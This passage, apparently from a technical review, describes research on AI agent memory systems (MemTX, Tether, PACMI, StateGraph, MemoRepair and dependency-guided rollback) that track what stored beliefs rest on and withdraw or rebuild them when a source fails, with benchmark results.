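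Singh notes that distributed truth maintenance assumes cooperative agents that represent information in the same way, and that it can undo steps of reasoning but not actions. In Singh's example, a patient decides to see a dentist on a friend's recommendation. If the friend withdraws the recommendation, the patient's system withdraws the decision, but it cannot undo treatment that has already taken place.

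### Separating a note from a belief

Language-model agents often rely on notes from other agents when they send emails, make bookings and issue refunds. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing memory systems for treating any note as true as soon as they accept it. It proposes a protocol, also called MemTX, that makes an agent record a belief first and commit to it only after checks.

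Suppose a customer-service agent looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. The agent writes this note inside a *transaction*, a batch of work that it can later commit or abandon. When the agent opens the transaction, MemTX takes a snapshot of the records the agent is allowed to see. The new note is *tentative*, and other agents can see it only under the most permissive reading setting. As the note passes checks, it can become *validated*, then *committed*, and finally *action-safe*. MemTX can also *quarantine* a doubtful record, mark it as *superseded* by a newer value, or *revoke* it permanently.

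To commit a record, MemTX runs four checks in order:

1. **Evidence.** The agent must have given the record a confidence of at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority rating of at least 0.9, as user input does.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the record is supposed to hold.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX compares the record with others about the same attribute of the same thing. If a rival was committed after the transaction's snapshot, the new record is out of date and MemTX rejects it. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a user for review. This check also stops an agent from deriving a record from a revoked one, or from publishing something derived from a private record.
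4. **Stability.** No record that the new one depends on, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting revocation.

The conflict check settles disagreements that Mason and Johnson's system would have left open. In the example store, the larger trial's finding that D does not lower blood pressure would replace C2 if the trial had more authority than the registry study, and MemTX would reject the finding if the trial had less. Either way, researchers could not use the store to compare the two findings while they waited for another trial.

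MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while any tentative record exists outside the transaction's snapshot. The agent's own drafts count, so it must commit or abandon the note about order 841 before it can issue the refund. A stricter setting also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record. That record need not relate to the action, so even the strict setting does not guarantee that the reasons for a refund have passed the checks.

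### Repair by type of record

When an agent revokes a record or abandons a transaction, MemTX follows the dependency edges to everything derived from the withdrawn material. What it does next depends on the type of record:

| Type of record | Repair |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revoke it |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it so that an agent can rebuild it from the remaining sources |
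| Reversible action | Log it as an action to compensate for |
| Irreversible action | Log it as an effect that has already escaped |

If the lookup about order 841 was wrong, MemTX revokes the belief that the order qualifies, quarantines any customer profile that mentions it, and flags any refund that has already gone out. For a reversible action, MemTX only logs an instruction to undo it, which someone still has to carry out. MemTX also decides in advance which tools are reversible, although a refund that can be reversed in the morning may have settled by the afternoon.

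These rules would withdraw too much in the example store. MemTX does not record that P4 alone is enough to support C2, and it forbids a committed record from having any revoked ancestor, so revoking P1 would remove C2 and C3 along with C1. C2 would survive only if an agent had also stored it as a separate record derived from P4 alone. Revocation is also permanent, so agents would have to write the conclusions again if the objection to P1 proved mistaken. Doyle's system avoids both the excess withdrawals and the need to rewrite conclusions.

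### 5.5 million states and a missed cascade

Li and colleagues tested whether the program follows its own rules. They required an irreversible action to go ahead exactly when its conditions hold, and every withdrawal to reach all recorded descendants, so no committed record should ever have a revoked ancestor.

The MemTX paper reports tests on 10,000 random sequences of operations, after which a program checked every possible sequence in a small version of the system. This version had four records, three simultaneous transactions, two types of record and at most ten steps. None of the 5,530,160 states it could reach broke the rules. The checker worked out the dependencies afresh from each record, so a mistake in MemTX's own list of descendants could not hide an error.

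The work exposed one bug, in which MemTX could fail to withdraw everything derived from a transaction that an agent had abandoned. Li and colleagues now keep that case as a permanent test. Withdrawals can start by revoking a committed record or by abandoning a draft, and someone testing only the more obvious route, revocation, would have missed the bug. The exhaustive search cannot rule out errors that need more than four records or ten steps. It also doesn't check whether agents record their dependencies correctly.

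### How MemTX performed

Li and colleagues found no existing test that covered these failures, so they wrote their own. The main suite has 90 cases, of which 60 are traps and 30 are controls. In the controls, the agents should complete a legitimate task, so a system that blocks everything will fail them. The cases cover six kinds of failure:

- a tool returns false information
- an old value arrives late and replaces a newer one
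- an agent relies on someone else's unfinished draft
- two records contradict each other
- private information leaks into a shared record
- a withdrawal fails to reach everything that depended on it

In one trap, a loan applicant's credit history and bank statements are private to the lender's underwriting team. A second agent has to prepare a risk score for an outside investor. It derives the score from both records, lists them as sources, and tries to publish the score. MemTX should refuse to commit it because its sources are private, even though each step looks reasonable alone.

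A harder set of 56 cases, with 40 traps and 16 controls, combines several failures. For example, a new contradiction may arrive while the system is still repairing an earlier error.

The researchers ran five language models with MemTX and with eight alternatives. Five of the alternatives are their own versions of published systems, and the other three are published systems to which they added one feature of MemTX. To pass a case, the agents had to commit the right beliefs, take every required action and no forbidden one, make the necessary retractions, and respect permissions. The table shows the percentage of cases passed, with the best alternative for each model:

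| Model | Main suite: MemTX | Main suite: best alternative | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, MemTX and an extended version of Cordon were statistically tied on the main suite, with MemTX passing two fewer cases. Cordon puts agents' actions into transactions, and the extended version adds cascading revocation. MemTX and the extended Cordon differed more in a further test of 24 simulated refund decisions based on the beliefs that each system had committed. The extended Cordon led to an irreversible action on a wrong value in a quarter of the decisions. MemTX led to no such errors with any of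 the five models, while the alternatives led to them in 12.5% to 50% of decisions.

The comparison favours MemTX because its designers also built the suite. They wrote the harder set so that a system will fail each group of traps if it lacks a particular part of MemTX. The results are good evidence that these parts work as intended, but much weaker evidence of how often such failures occur in practice or how MemTX would handle failures its designers did not anticipate.

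Li and colleagues also removed parts of MemTX one at a time. Removing the conflict check, the permission check or the cascade of withdrawals lowered the score on the main suite by about 11 percentage points in each case. Replacing the type-specific repair rules with a rule that simply revokes every dependent record did not change the number of cases passed in either suite. The type-specific rules also record which actions need attention, but this did not count towards the score in either suite.

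### The cost in blocked work

With its usual settings, MemTX let through 93.3% to 97.8% of legitimate actions, depending on the model. The alternatives let through 91.1% to 97.8%, so MemTX did not gain its advantage by refusing more actions. MemTX used as much as 9% more text than the version of Cordon with revocation.

Those tests did not use the strict setting that requires an action-safe record. When Li and colleagues applied it to every transaction, the effect depended on whether the store's existing records were already action-safe. If they were, the results for four of the five models changed by about one case at most. If none were, agents could not see the records they needed, and each model passed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases. Many of the additional failures were legitimate tasks that only required reading committed records.

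Applying the strict setting only to tasks that called for an irreversible action caused far fewer failures than applying it to every task. Even with a new store, no model lost more than four of the 90 main cases, and four of the models did as well or better on the harder set. Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest model on that set, passed six fewer cases. The same choice would arise for a new concept store, since at first none of its entries would have a record of passing checks.

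### What agents leave out

An agent can get around some of the checks by trying again. Suppose MemTX rejects an old value because a newer one was committed after the agent's snapshot. If the agent opens another transaction, its new snapshot includes the newer value, so the old one no longer counts as late. MemTX then compares only the authority of the sources, and the old value may win. With three of the five models, no system stopped the out-of-date value in these cases.

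Every system also failed every case in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent lists the private record as a source, as in the loan example. But GPT-5.5 copied the information without listing its source, so MemTX had no dependency edge to check.

The same omission prevents withdrawal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MemTX will never repair a derivation that nobody recorded. They conclude that the record of a source has to stay with the content until someone acts on that content, even when an agent copies it without saying so, and they leave this as an open problem.

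## Tether: tracking what an AI agent's stored verdicts rest on

MemTX can withdraw a conclusion only if an agent has listed the conclusion's sources and someone has reported which record is wrong. People rarely do either in ordinary conversation. For example, a user might paste in a build log that happens to show how two pieces of software are connected, and much later mention a security problem while asking for something else. Wang and colleagues designed Tether, a memory system published in October 2026, to pick up both kinds of information from the conversation.

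Tether is for agents that publish software, datasets and similar objects online. Before publishing an object, the agent should verify it, for example with a signature check or a security scan. These checks can be slow or expensive, so the agent stores the result, or *verdict*, and relies on it the next time.

### The revoked key

In one test conversation, the user pastes in a list of software components showing that a library, grouse v2, uses a model, aspen v3, whose signature comes from a key, onyx v4. The agent checks all three, they pass, and it stores the verdicts. In session 23, the user mentions a notice that onyx v4 has been revoked. Six sessions later, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent searches its memory and finds the record that grouse v2 passed, which was true when the agent stored it, but nothing about onyx. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts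 published grouse and two other objects whose support had failed, without checking any of them.

An object passes if it has no fault of its own and everything it rests on passes:

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) and pass(*u*) for every *u* that *v* rests on

Revoking onyx v4 makes own(onyx v4) false, so aspen v3 fails, and grouse v2 fails in turn. Wang and colleagues count the steps from each object to the nearest failure, which gives 0 for onyx, 1 for aspen and 2 for grouse. The notice concerns the object at distance 0, but the user may ask for one several steps away.

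The agent sees about ten stored records for each request. A search for grouse can return the same ten whether or not onyx is still valid, so the agent is like the reader who found C3 without P1 or P4. Only a fresh check can show that the library now fails.

In the tests, when the agent relied on an outdated pass and had no record about the failed object in view, it published 645 of 657 failing objects. With such a record in view, it still published 199 of 318, often because it saw only fragments of the chain connecting the failed object to the one it was publishing.

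### Recording dependencies early and using them late

When the agent verifies grouse, the list showing that grouse uses aspen is visible in the conversation, but it is long out of view by the time the revocation arrives. Tether therefore records the dependency with the verdict and uses it when someone later asks for the object.

After each session, a language model called the *writer* reads the transcript and about ten related records, then updates the store. It marks each verdict "true" (passed), "false" (failed) or "null" (not established). Tether adds one field to each verdict, `derived_from`, which lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. For example, the verdict on grouse v2 lists aspen v3, and the verdict on aspen v3 lists onyx v4. The writer's instructions are the same as for the ordinary fact memory, plus one paragraph about this field.

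When a request comes in, Tether follows these links through the whole store before showing the agent any records. It counts a version as bad if its own verdict is false or null, or if a higher version of the same object appears anywhere in the store. If a passing verdict rests on a bad version, directly or through other objects, Tether shows that verdict to the agent as null.

Once the writer has recorded that onyx v4 failed, the verdicts on aspen v3 and grouse v2 both appear as null. The agent checks grouse, finds that it fails, and holds it back. The agent never sees the links, and following them doesn't require a language model.

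Doyle's system stores a new label when it withdraws an entry, whereas Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged and recomputes the withdrawal at every read. If the failed support later passes again, the verdict can return without repair.

Wang and colleagues also tried saving the withdrawn verdicts as null. The share of failing objects that the agent published because of a failure further up the chain rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The writer later read these nulls as if someone had reported them in a conversation. It saw them in 443 of 1,637 updates and changed 53 back to true. It also left more failed objects marked as passing, 68 of 509 compared with 25.

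The rule about higher versions is deliberately cautious. A library built on aspen v3 may still be sound after aspen v4 comes out, but Tether makes the agent check it again. In the main test, Tether withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on objects that still passed, and this rule caused all of those withdrawals. Rechecking does not clear the withdrawal, so the agent has to repeat the check at each later request that relies on the verdict.

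Like MemTX, Tether cannot record that one support is enough, so in the example store it too would withdraw C2 and C3 after the loss of P1. The software in these tests needs all its components, so the tests do not measure this kind of over-withdrawal. An unnecessary withdrawal makes Tether run one extra check, but in a store of research findings, checking a conclusion might mean redoing the research.

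### Tests on simulated histories

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates long conversation histories about objects that depend on one another. The main dataset has 60 simulated worlds covering software, research and manufacturing. In the research worlds, papers rest on analyses, which rest on datasets and protocols. Some worlds contain simple chains, while others have a single object with 11 to 13 dependents.

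A language model given no information about the hypothesis writes the user's messages. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and a notice about it names only the object that failed. Sometimes there is no notice, and the agent discovers the failure through its own check. Every memory system receives the same recorded conversations.

The agent then handles 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. It can check an object, publish it or hold it back. A check shows whether the object passes, but not why. The instructions tell the agent to reuse what its memory establishes and check only what remains unsettled.

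The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model in every role. "Failure upstream" means the object failed only because of something it rested on.

| Memory | Failing objects published, failure upstream | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; check everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
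| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Separate facts, withdrawing every earlier verdict after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The memory of separate facts uses the same writer instructions and search method as Tether but records no dependencies, so comparing the two shows what the links add. It published only 1.2% of objects that had themselves failed, but 55% of objects one step from the failure and 71% of objects three or more steps away.

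With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure, compared with 844 with separate facts. It made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. All four errors came from one world, where the writer never recorded the original failures. The agent also published 11 objects that had themselves failed, each after a user mentioned the failure while asking for something else.

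Withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure was just as safe for objects with an upstream failure, but it needed 32% more checks and made the agent recheck nearly every unaffected object. The failures in FALLOUT come late and close together, which favors this method. If failures kept arriving, the agent would end up checking almost everything.

### Why existing memories miss these failures

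Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are general-purpose memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, A-Mem keeps linked notes, and Graphiti builds a network of facts with dates. Their results differ mainly because the agent trusted them to different degrees.

A-Mem's notes mentioned the failed object in over 99% of the cases where it mattered. But they took up 39,300 characters per request, compared with 2,400 for Tether, and the agent treated them as background and checked most objects anyway. In another test, the agent was told to rely on its memory, and some dependencies were harder to record. It published 37% of the objects with upstream failures when using A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti, and 12% with Tether.

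Graphiti marks an old fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it, but a notice about a key does not contradict the statement that a library passed. Even for the objects that failed, Graphiti invalidated only 90 of 184 earlier statements that they passed. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found that Graphiti's default search ignores these marks, so it can still return facts that have been withdrawn.

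*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), from a separate research group, found the same weakness in everyday conversations. It tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories. In some, the user gives a rule, such as switching to a particular medicine if their condition changes to high blood pressure, and later reports that change. The systems averaged 3% on questions about the new value. When the change made the old value doubtful and no rule supplied a new one, they averaged 1%. Most had stored both the earlier information and the change, but did not retrieve the change or did not use it.

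These tests used GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.7 in the simplest system, which keeps all its notes in one file, partly closed the gap at about 70 times the cost. Opus worked out the consequences of each change when it updated the file, so a later search could find the new value directly. Tether only withdraws the old value and leaves the agent to establish a new one.

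### Showing the agent more

A larger window helps only to a limited extent. When Wang and colleagues showed both the writer and the agent the entire store of separate facts, which took eight times as much memory text per request, the agent still published 25% of the objects with upstream failures. It had all the information it needed to trace the dependencies but did not do so reliably.

Another version showed the agent the records behind each verdict instead of withdrawing the verdict. The agent made slightly fewer checks per object (0.56 instead of 0.63), but it published 2.6% of the objects with upstream failures and used 55% more tokens, the units of text that language models process. Following the links in ordinary code was safer and used fewer tokens than asking the agent to reason about them.

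### What the tracking costs

Each dependency edge takes about 80 bytes, and the edges make up 11% of Tether's store. Recording them increases the writer's token use by 21%. Following the edges takes a median of 0.07 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to a single call to a language model.

The larger cost is keeping a memory at all, since an agent that checks everything needs no writer and reads no stored records. With 12 requests per history, Tether saves money if a check uses more than about 5,400 tokens. This threshold falls towards 1,600 tokens as each history serves more requests, because the writer's cost is spread over more of them. If checks use fewer tokens than the threshold, it is cheaper to run them all.

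### When dependencies go unrecorded

In the main test, the user states each dependency in the same message that asks for the verdict, and the writer records 99.8% of these dependencies. Wang and colleagues made another dataset in which the dependency and the request for a verdict can arrive in different sessions.

| When the user states the dependency | Edges recorded | Failing objects published, failure upstream |
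|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session before | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions after | 65.8% | 22.1% |

If the dependency comes before the verdict, the writer has to find the dependency among the ten or so records it retrieves. It recorded all 274 edges whose dependency was among those records, and none of the 52 whose dependency was not. If the dependency comes later, the writer has to add it to the stored verdict. It did so for only 162 of the 236 edges where the verdict was in view. In most of the other 74 cases, it saved the dependency as a separate fact and left the verdict unchanged.

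The instructions probably contributed to this second problem, because they call for the writer to update a verdict when its standing changes, and learning what a verdict rests on does not change its standing. Wang and colleagues suggest attaching edges to the dependency records themselves, so that old verdicts would not need updating.

The missing edges account for almost all the errors. When the whole chain was recorded, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects, compared with 40 of 81 when an edge was missing. Supplying the correct edges reduced the overall publication rate for upstream failures in this dataset from 9.1% to 0.2%.

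Deleting edges at random from the main dataset had a similar effect:

| Edges deleted | Failing objects published, failure upstream |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 21.2% |

If each edge has a probability *p* of being missing, a chain of *d* edges has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup> of having at least one missing edge. With 10% of edges missing, this probability is 10% for one edge, 19% for two and 27% for three. Tether's error rate is roughly this probability multiplied by the error rate for separate facts at the same distance. Missing edges therefore do more harm in a store with longer chains. Adding false edges did not make the agent less safe, but adding 20% as many false edges as there were recorded edges doubled the checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30.

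### Weaker writers

The quality of the records also depends on the model that writes them. Wang and colleagues repeated the main test with three other models, using each as both writer and agent:

| Model | Separate facts: failing objects published, failure upstream | Tether: failing objects published, failure upstream |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8% | 11.4% |
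| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 77.6% | 30.1% |

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the writer, about half of Tether's 411 errors on upstream failures involved a missing edge. In the rest, the writer had never recorded the original failure, so no method of following links could have found it. Qwen missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Luna.

Tether was less safe than separate facts for objects that had themselves failed, publishing 24.4% of them compared with 8.8%. The dependency links play no part in these cases. But the writer left the failed object's own verdict marked as passing about twice as often when it also had to record dependencies, so the extra task may have interfered with updating the verdict.

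When the same model acted as the agent with A-Mem, Graphiti or Mem0, it checked nearly everything and published almost no failing objects. Where even one unsafe publication is unacceptable, Wang and colleagues advise verifying everything whenever the agent's dependency records may be incomplete.

### Real security advisories

Wang and colleagues also tested Tether on 24 security advisories for software written in Go. They used real libraries, whose `go.mod` files list the versions they require, and fictional services that depended on those libraries. Tether's writer recorded 99.4% of the dependencies between the versions in the test.

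When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to check the affected versions, the agent published none of the objects with an upstream failure when it used Tether, compared with 62% when it used separate facts.

When the user pasted in the advisory while asking for something else, the writer usually failed to work out which stored versions fell within the advisory's range. It recorded a failed version for only 1 of 12 such advisories. With either memory, the agent then published about two thirds of the vulnerable versions themselves.

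Tether still prevented the agent from publishing anything that depended on them, but only because of the rule about higher versions. The store already listed the fixed version of each vulnerable module, so Tether had withdrawn the verdicts that rested on older versions before the advisory arrived. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of these dependents.

The rule would probably have greater drawbacks in practice than in this test, because real registries often contain several sound versions of the same module. The test also counts a library as failing if it requires any vulnerable version, even if the library never runs the vulnerable code. The advisories that users forwarded came from only five modules, so the good result for them is based on a narrow sample.

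### PACMI: when the dependencies are given

Yiqi Wang, who led the work on Tether, also led a study in *PACMI* of what a system can do with hand-annotated dependencies (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

PACMI replaces Doyle's "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. Suppose C2 in the example store rested only on P4 (the registry study), and new evidence replaced P4. PACMI would mark P4 as superseded, C2 as needing verification, and C3, which used C2, as historical only.

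These states raise or lower an entry's rank in a search. For questions about the present, active entries get a bonus of 0.12 and superseded entries a penalty of 0.22. For questions about the past, superseded entries get a bonus instead. PACMI also checks whether a question assumes something outdated and, if so, prompts the model to correct the assumption.

The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each, and PACMI answered 297 of the 300 correctly. The best alternative answered 271. In another comparison, a language model that rewrote outdated memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had erased the old values. PACMI answered all of them.

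Tracing the effects of a change through the dependencies affected the answers much less than in FALLOUT. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3. The two versions disagreed on 14 questions, of which the full system got 11 right. If the step made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Removing the check for outdated assumptions mattered much more, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained one.

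The small size of the test probably explains the difference from FALLOUT. Each case has only six old memories and one new piece of evidence, and PACMI shows the model five of these seven entries. The new evidence was among them 98.7% of the time, so the model could usually see what had changed and work out the consequences itself. In FALLOUT, the model usually cannot see the failure. The PACMI benchmark also cannot measure whether a system withdraws too many entries when it follows dependencies, because every entry downstream of a change is affected.

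### StateGraph: when nobody states the dependencies

FALLOUT's users always state dependencies explicitly, though sometimes in a different session. A third study led by Yiqi Wang, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presents StateGraph, which also tries to infer dependencies that nobody has stated.

StateGraph first finds pairs of entries that might be connected. For each pair, it prompts a language model to judge whether the second entry would still hold if the first failed and everything else stayed the same. If not, the dependency is strict. If the second entry would still hold but the first contributes to it, the dependency is weak.

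In the example store, C3 depends strictly on P5. C2 depends only weakly on C1, because P4 also supports C2. Suppose P4, the registry study, arrived after StateGraph had classified C2's dependence on C1 as strict. If C1 then failed, StateGraph would check for other support before withdrawing C2, find P4, and keep C2, whereas Tether would withdraw C2.

The researchers tested StateGraph on 50 cases they had written themselves. In one, a user corrects the delivery address for a parcel. The courier label, the estimated delivery day and an email announcing that day all depend on the old address, while a gift note does not. StateGraph marked the first three as out of date and left the note alone.

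Across all the cases, StateGraph scored 61.7% for recovering dependencies, on a measure that penalises both missing and false edges. It did better at deciding what to withdraw, because many edge errors do not change whether an entry should stay:

| Version | Sound entries wrongly withdrawn | Dependent entries wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| No search for other support | 21.0% | 10.0% |
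| No question about what would happen if the first entry failed | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| No tracing through dependencies | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| Language model revises the full history directly | 29.0% | 42.0% |

The full system used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 7,500 for a language model revising the history directly. Most of the reduction in over-withdrawal took few extra tokens. The search for other support, for example, used only about 800 of the 12,500.

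These figures describe only the state of the store. The researchers left out their results on agents' actions because their records were incomplete, and they had also lost count of how many times they ran each test. The same language model proposes and checks the dependencies, so it may repeat its own mistakes. People find the task difficult too. Human annotators' agreement was 0.79 on the status of entries but only 0.56 on the type of dependency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

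## Rebuilding what was withdrawn: MemoRepair, selective replay and MemShift

When Tether withdraws a verdict, the agent can replace it by running the same check again. Most entries in a concept store have no such check. If a summary or conclusion loses part of its support, someone has to write a new version from the support that remains, and readers have to go without it until then. If a language model writes the new version, it may get it wrong, so a store can withdraw every entry it should and still end up with false ones.

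### Withdrawing everything before rebuilding

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, present a method for repairing an agent's memory after someone deletes or corrects a record, or after one of the agent's tools changes its interface. The memory holds records, saved tool outputs, summaries and *skills*, which are procedures the agent has learned from earlier tasks. The method, MemoRepair, has five steps:

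1. Follow the dependency edges from the affected record and withdraw everything they reach.
2. Decide how to rebuild each withdrawn item. A program can rerun a fixed calculation, and a language model can rewrite a summary or a procedure. If too little support remains, the item stays out.
3. Choose which of these repairs are worth making.
4. Make the chosen repairs in order, starting with the items that others need.
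5. Test each new version and publish the ones that pass. If an item fails, it stays withdrawn, and so does anything that needs it.

Skipping the first step cut the repair time roughly in half, but agents could then use every outdated item until the repair was over.

If P1 were withdrawn from the example store, MemoRepair would also withdraw C1, C2 and C3, even though P4 alone is enough to support C2. A language model would then rewrite C2 from the registry study, and C3 from the new C2 and P5. Delete-and-rederive does the same in a database, where the facts come back unchanged. MemTX, the protocol from Li and colleagues, also takes summaries out of use until an agent rebuilds them, but it does not select the ones worth rebuilding.

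### Choosing what to rebuild

MemoRepair gives each withdrawn item a value and a repair cost. It then looks for the set of repairs with the highest total of value − λ × cost, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. If the set includes an item, it must also include every withdrawn item that item needs.

Suppose the registry corrects its patient records. The store replaces P4 and withdraws four entries that authors derived from the old version: C2, C3, C5 (an estimate of how many patients could take drug D) and C6 (a hospital budget that relies on C3 and C5). The values and costs below are invented, and λ is 0.3, as in Zhao and colleagues' main tests.

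| Entry | Withdrawn entries it needs | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: D lowers blood pressure | none | 3 | 20 | −3 |
| C3: the guideline recommends D | C2 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| C5: number of patients | none | 1 | 20 | −5 |
| C6: hospital budget | C3 and C5 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

C2 is not worth rebuilding on its own, but C3 depends on it, and together they have a net value of 1. Adding C6 would gain 3 but would also require C5, which loses 5. The best choice is to rebuild C2 and C3 and leave out C5 and C6.

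Checking every combination would take too long in a large store, so MemoRepair turns the choice into a *minimum cut* problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Imagine a network of pipes between a source and a drain:

- A pipe runs from the source to each entry with a positive net value, and its capacity is that value. C3's pipe has a capacity of 4 and C6's has 3.
- A pipe runs from each entry with a negative net value to the drain, and its capacity is the size of the loss. C2's pipe has a capacity of 3 and C5's has 5.
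- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each entry to every entry it needs, so from C3 to C2, from C6 to C3 and from C6 to C5.

The task is to stop all flow from the source to the drain by cutting pipes with the lowest total capacity. The entries that remain on the source's side are the ones to rebuild. The smallest cut here goes through C6's pipe from the source and C2's pipe to the drain, for a total of 6. The first 3 is the value lost by leaving C6 out, and the other 3 is the loss accepted by rebuilding C2. Rebuilding nothing would require cutting both pipes from the source, for a total of 7, and rebuilding everything would require cutting both pipes to the drain, for a total of 8. The smallest cut never goes through a pipe of unlimited capacity, so the solution never includes an entry without the entries it needs.

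Jean-Claude Picard published this link between choosing a set and cutting a network in 1976. It works when a weight puts cost on the same scale as value, as λ does here. With a fixed budget, the choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is much harder in general. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that favours items with the best ratio of value to cost. In all six tests, it rebuilt fewer items than the minimum cut and had a higher cost.

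### How much comes back

The tests used two collections of agents' records: ToolBench, which covers tool use, and MemoryArena, which covers long tasks spread over several sessions. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to agents. MemoRepair left none. This follows from its design as long as the dependency records are complete, and simply deleting every affected item would do the same. The results for rebuilding are more informative:

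| Collection | Change | Items rebuilt by full repair | Items rebuilt by MemoRepair | Cost compared with full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | New tool interface | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | New tool interface | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

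On ToolBench, MemoRepair made 91.1% to 94.3% of the repairs that full repair achieved, using 57% to 66% of the resources. But even full repair restored fewer than half of the items that had a repair method. After deletions on MemoryArena, it restored only 5.5%, because most items needed the deleted record. On both collections, the most items could be rebuilt after corrections, because a correction supplies a replacement. A concept store would likewise recover more conclusions if whoever objected to a premise also offered a better one.

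Zhao and colleagues also report that MemoRepair improved a task score. They calculate this score from the number of missing and outdated items, so it does not show whether agents completed more tasks.

Rebuilt items need thorough testing. Checking only a new version's format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only its performance on earlier tasks gave 29.8%. No faulty versions passed the full set of checks in this test, though a version that passes could still fail in situations the checks do not cover.

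Some skills are adjustments to a language model's weights, which withdrawing a record does not change. Repairing only the store scored 12.5% on a measure of how well the model suppressed the withdrawn material, barely above the 8.7% without any repair. Adding a step that retrained the weights to forget the material raised the score to 86.4%. Retraining without repairing the store left 83.4% of the agent's actions dependent on outdated information, because the agent could still read the old items. A concept store would need both kinds of repair if the models that read it had been trained on its entries.

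### One missing edge in a hundred

MemoRepair's guarantee fails quickly when dependency edges are missing. Zhao and colleagues deleted edges at random and counted the affected items that stayed in service:

| Edges missing | Affected items left in service | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>19</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column shows the chance that a chain of 19 edges is missing at least one, calculated as for Tether. The close match suggests that withdrawing a typical item depended on about 19 edges all being present. Missing edges did less harm in Tether's tests, where chains were much shorter. A mature concept store could easily have longer chains than either test. Even if an author forgets only one source in a hundred, which is careful by most standards, the store might still miss a sixth or more of what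 it should withdraw.

### Replaying only what the answer needs

An agent may have acted on a faulty record before anyone notices the fault. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Yiqi Wang, aims to correct both the agent's answer and its memory without repeating all the agent's work.

In one of their cases, a customer-service agent has correctly recorded that an order has shipped and that its refund window is 30 days. When the agent later updates this summary, the window becomes 45 days, and it gives a customer the wrong figure. Someone identifies the new summary as faulty, and the method, *dependency-guided rollback*, then does the following:

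1. It finds the step that wrote the faulty summary and follows the recorded dependencies forward. Here they lead to 21 affected records and steps. A step that merely happened later does not count.
2. It keeps any affected item that also has a source outside the affected group. Four other stored records survive for this reason.
3. It deletes the faulty summary and marks the unsupported claims and answers as invalid.
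4. It repeats the step that wrote the summary and the steps that lead to the final answer. The agent writes a new summary with the 30-day window and corrects its answer.

Repeating a step can mean collecting evidence again. In a shopping case, a false record listed one shop's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a more expensive shop. Deleting the record did not supply the true price. Rollback ran the price comparison again and found the cheapest shop, while all six alternatives tested failed.

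Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer service, using GPT-4o, now an old model. They inserted the faults themselves and identified the faulty records for every method. The main alternative used a language model to plan the repair. To check whether a repair lasted, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the final request.

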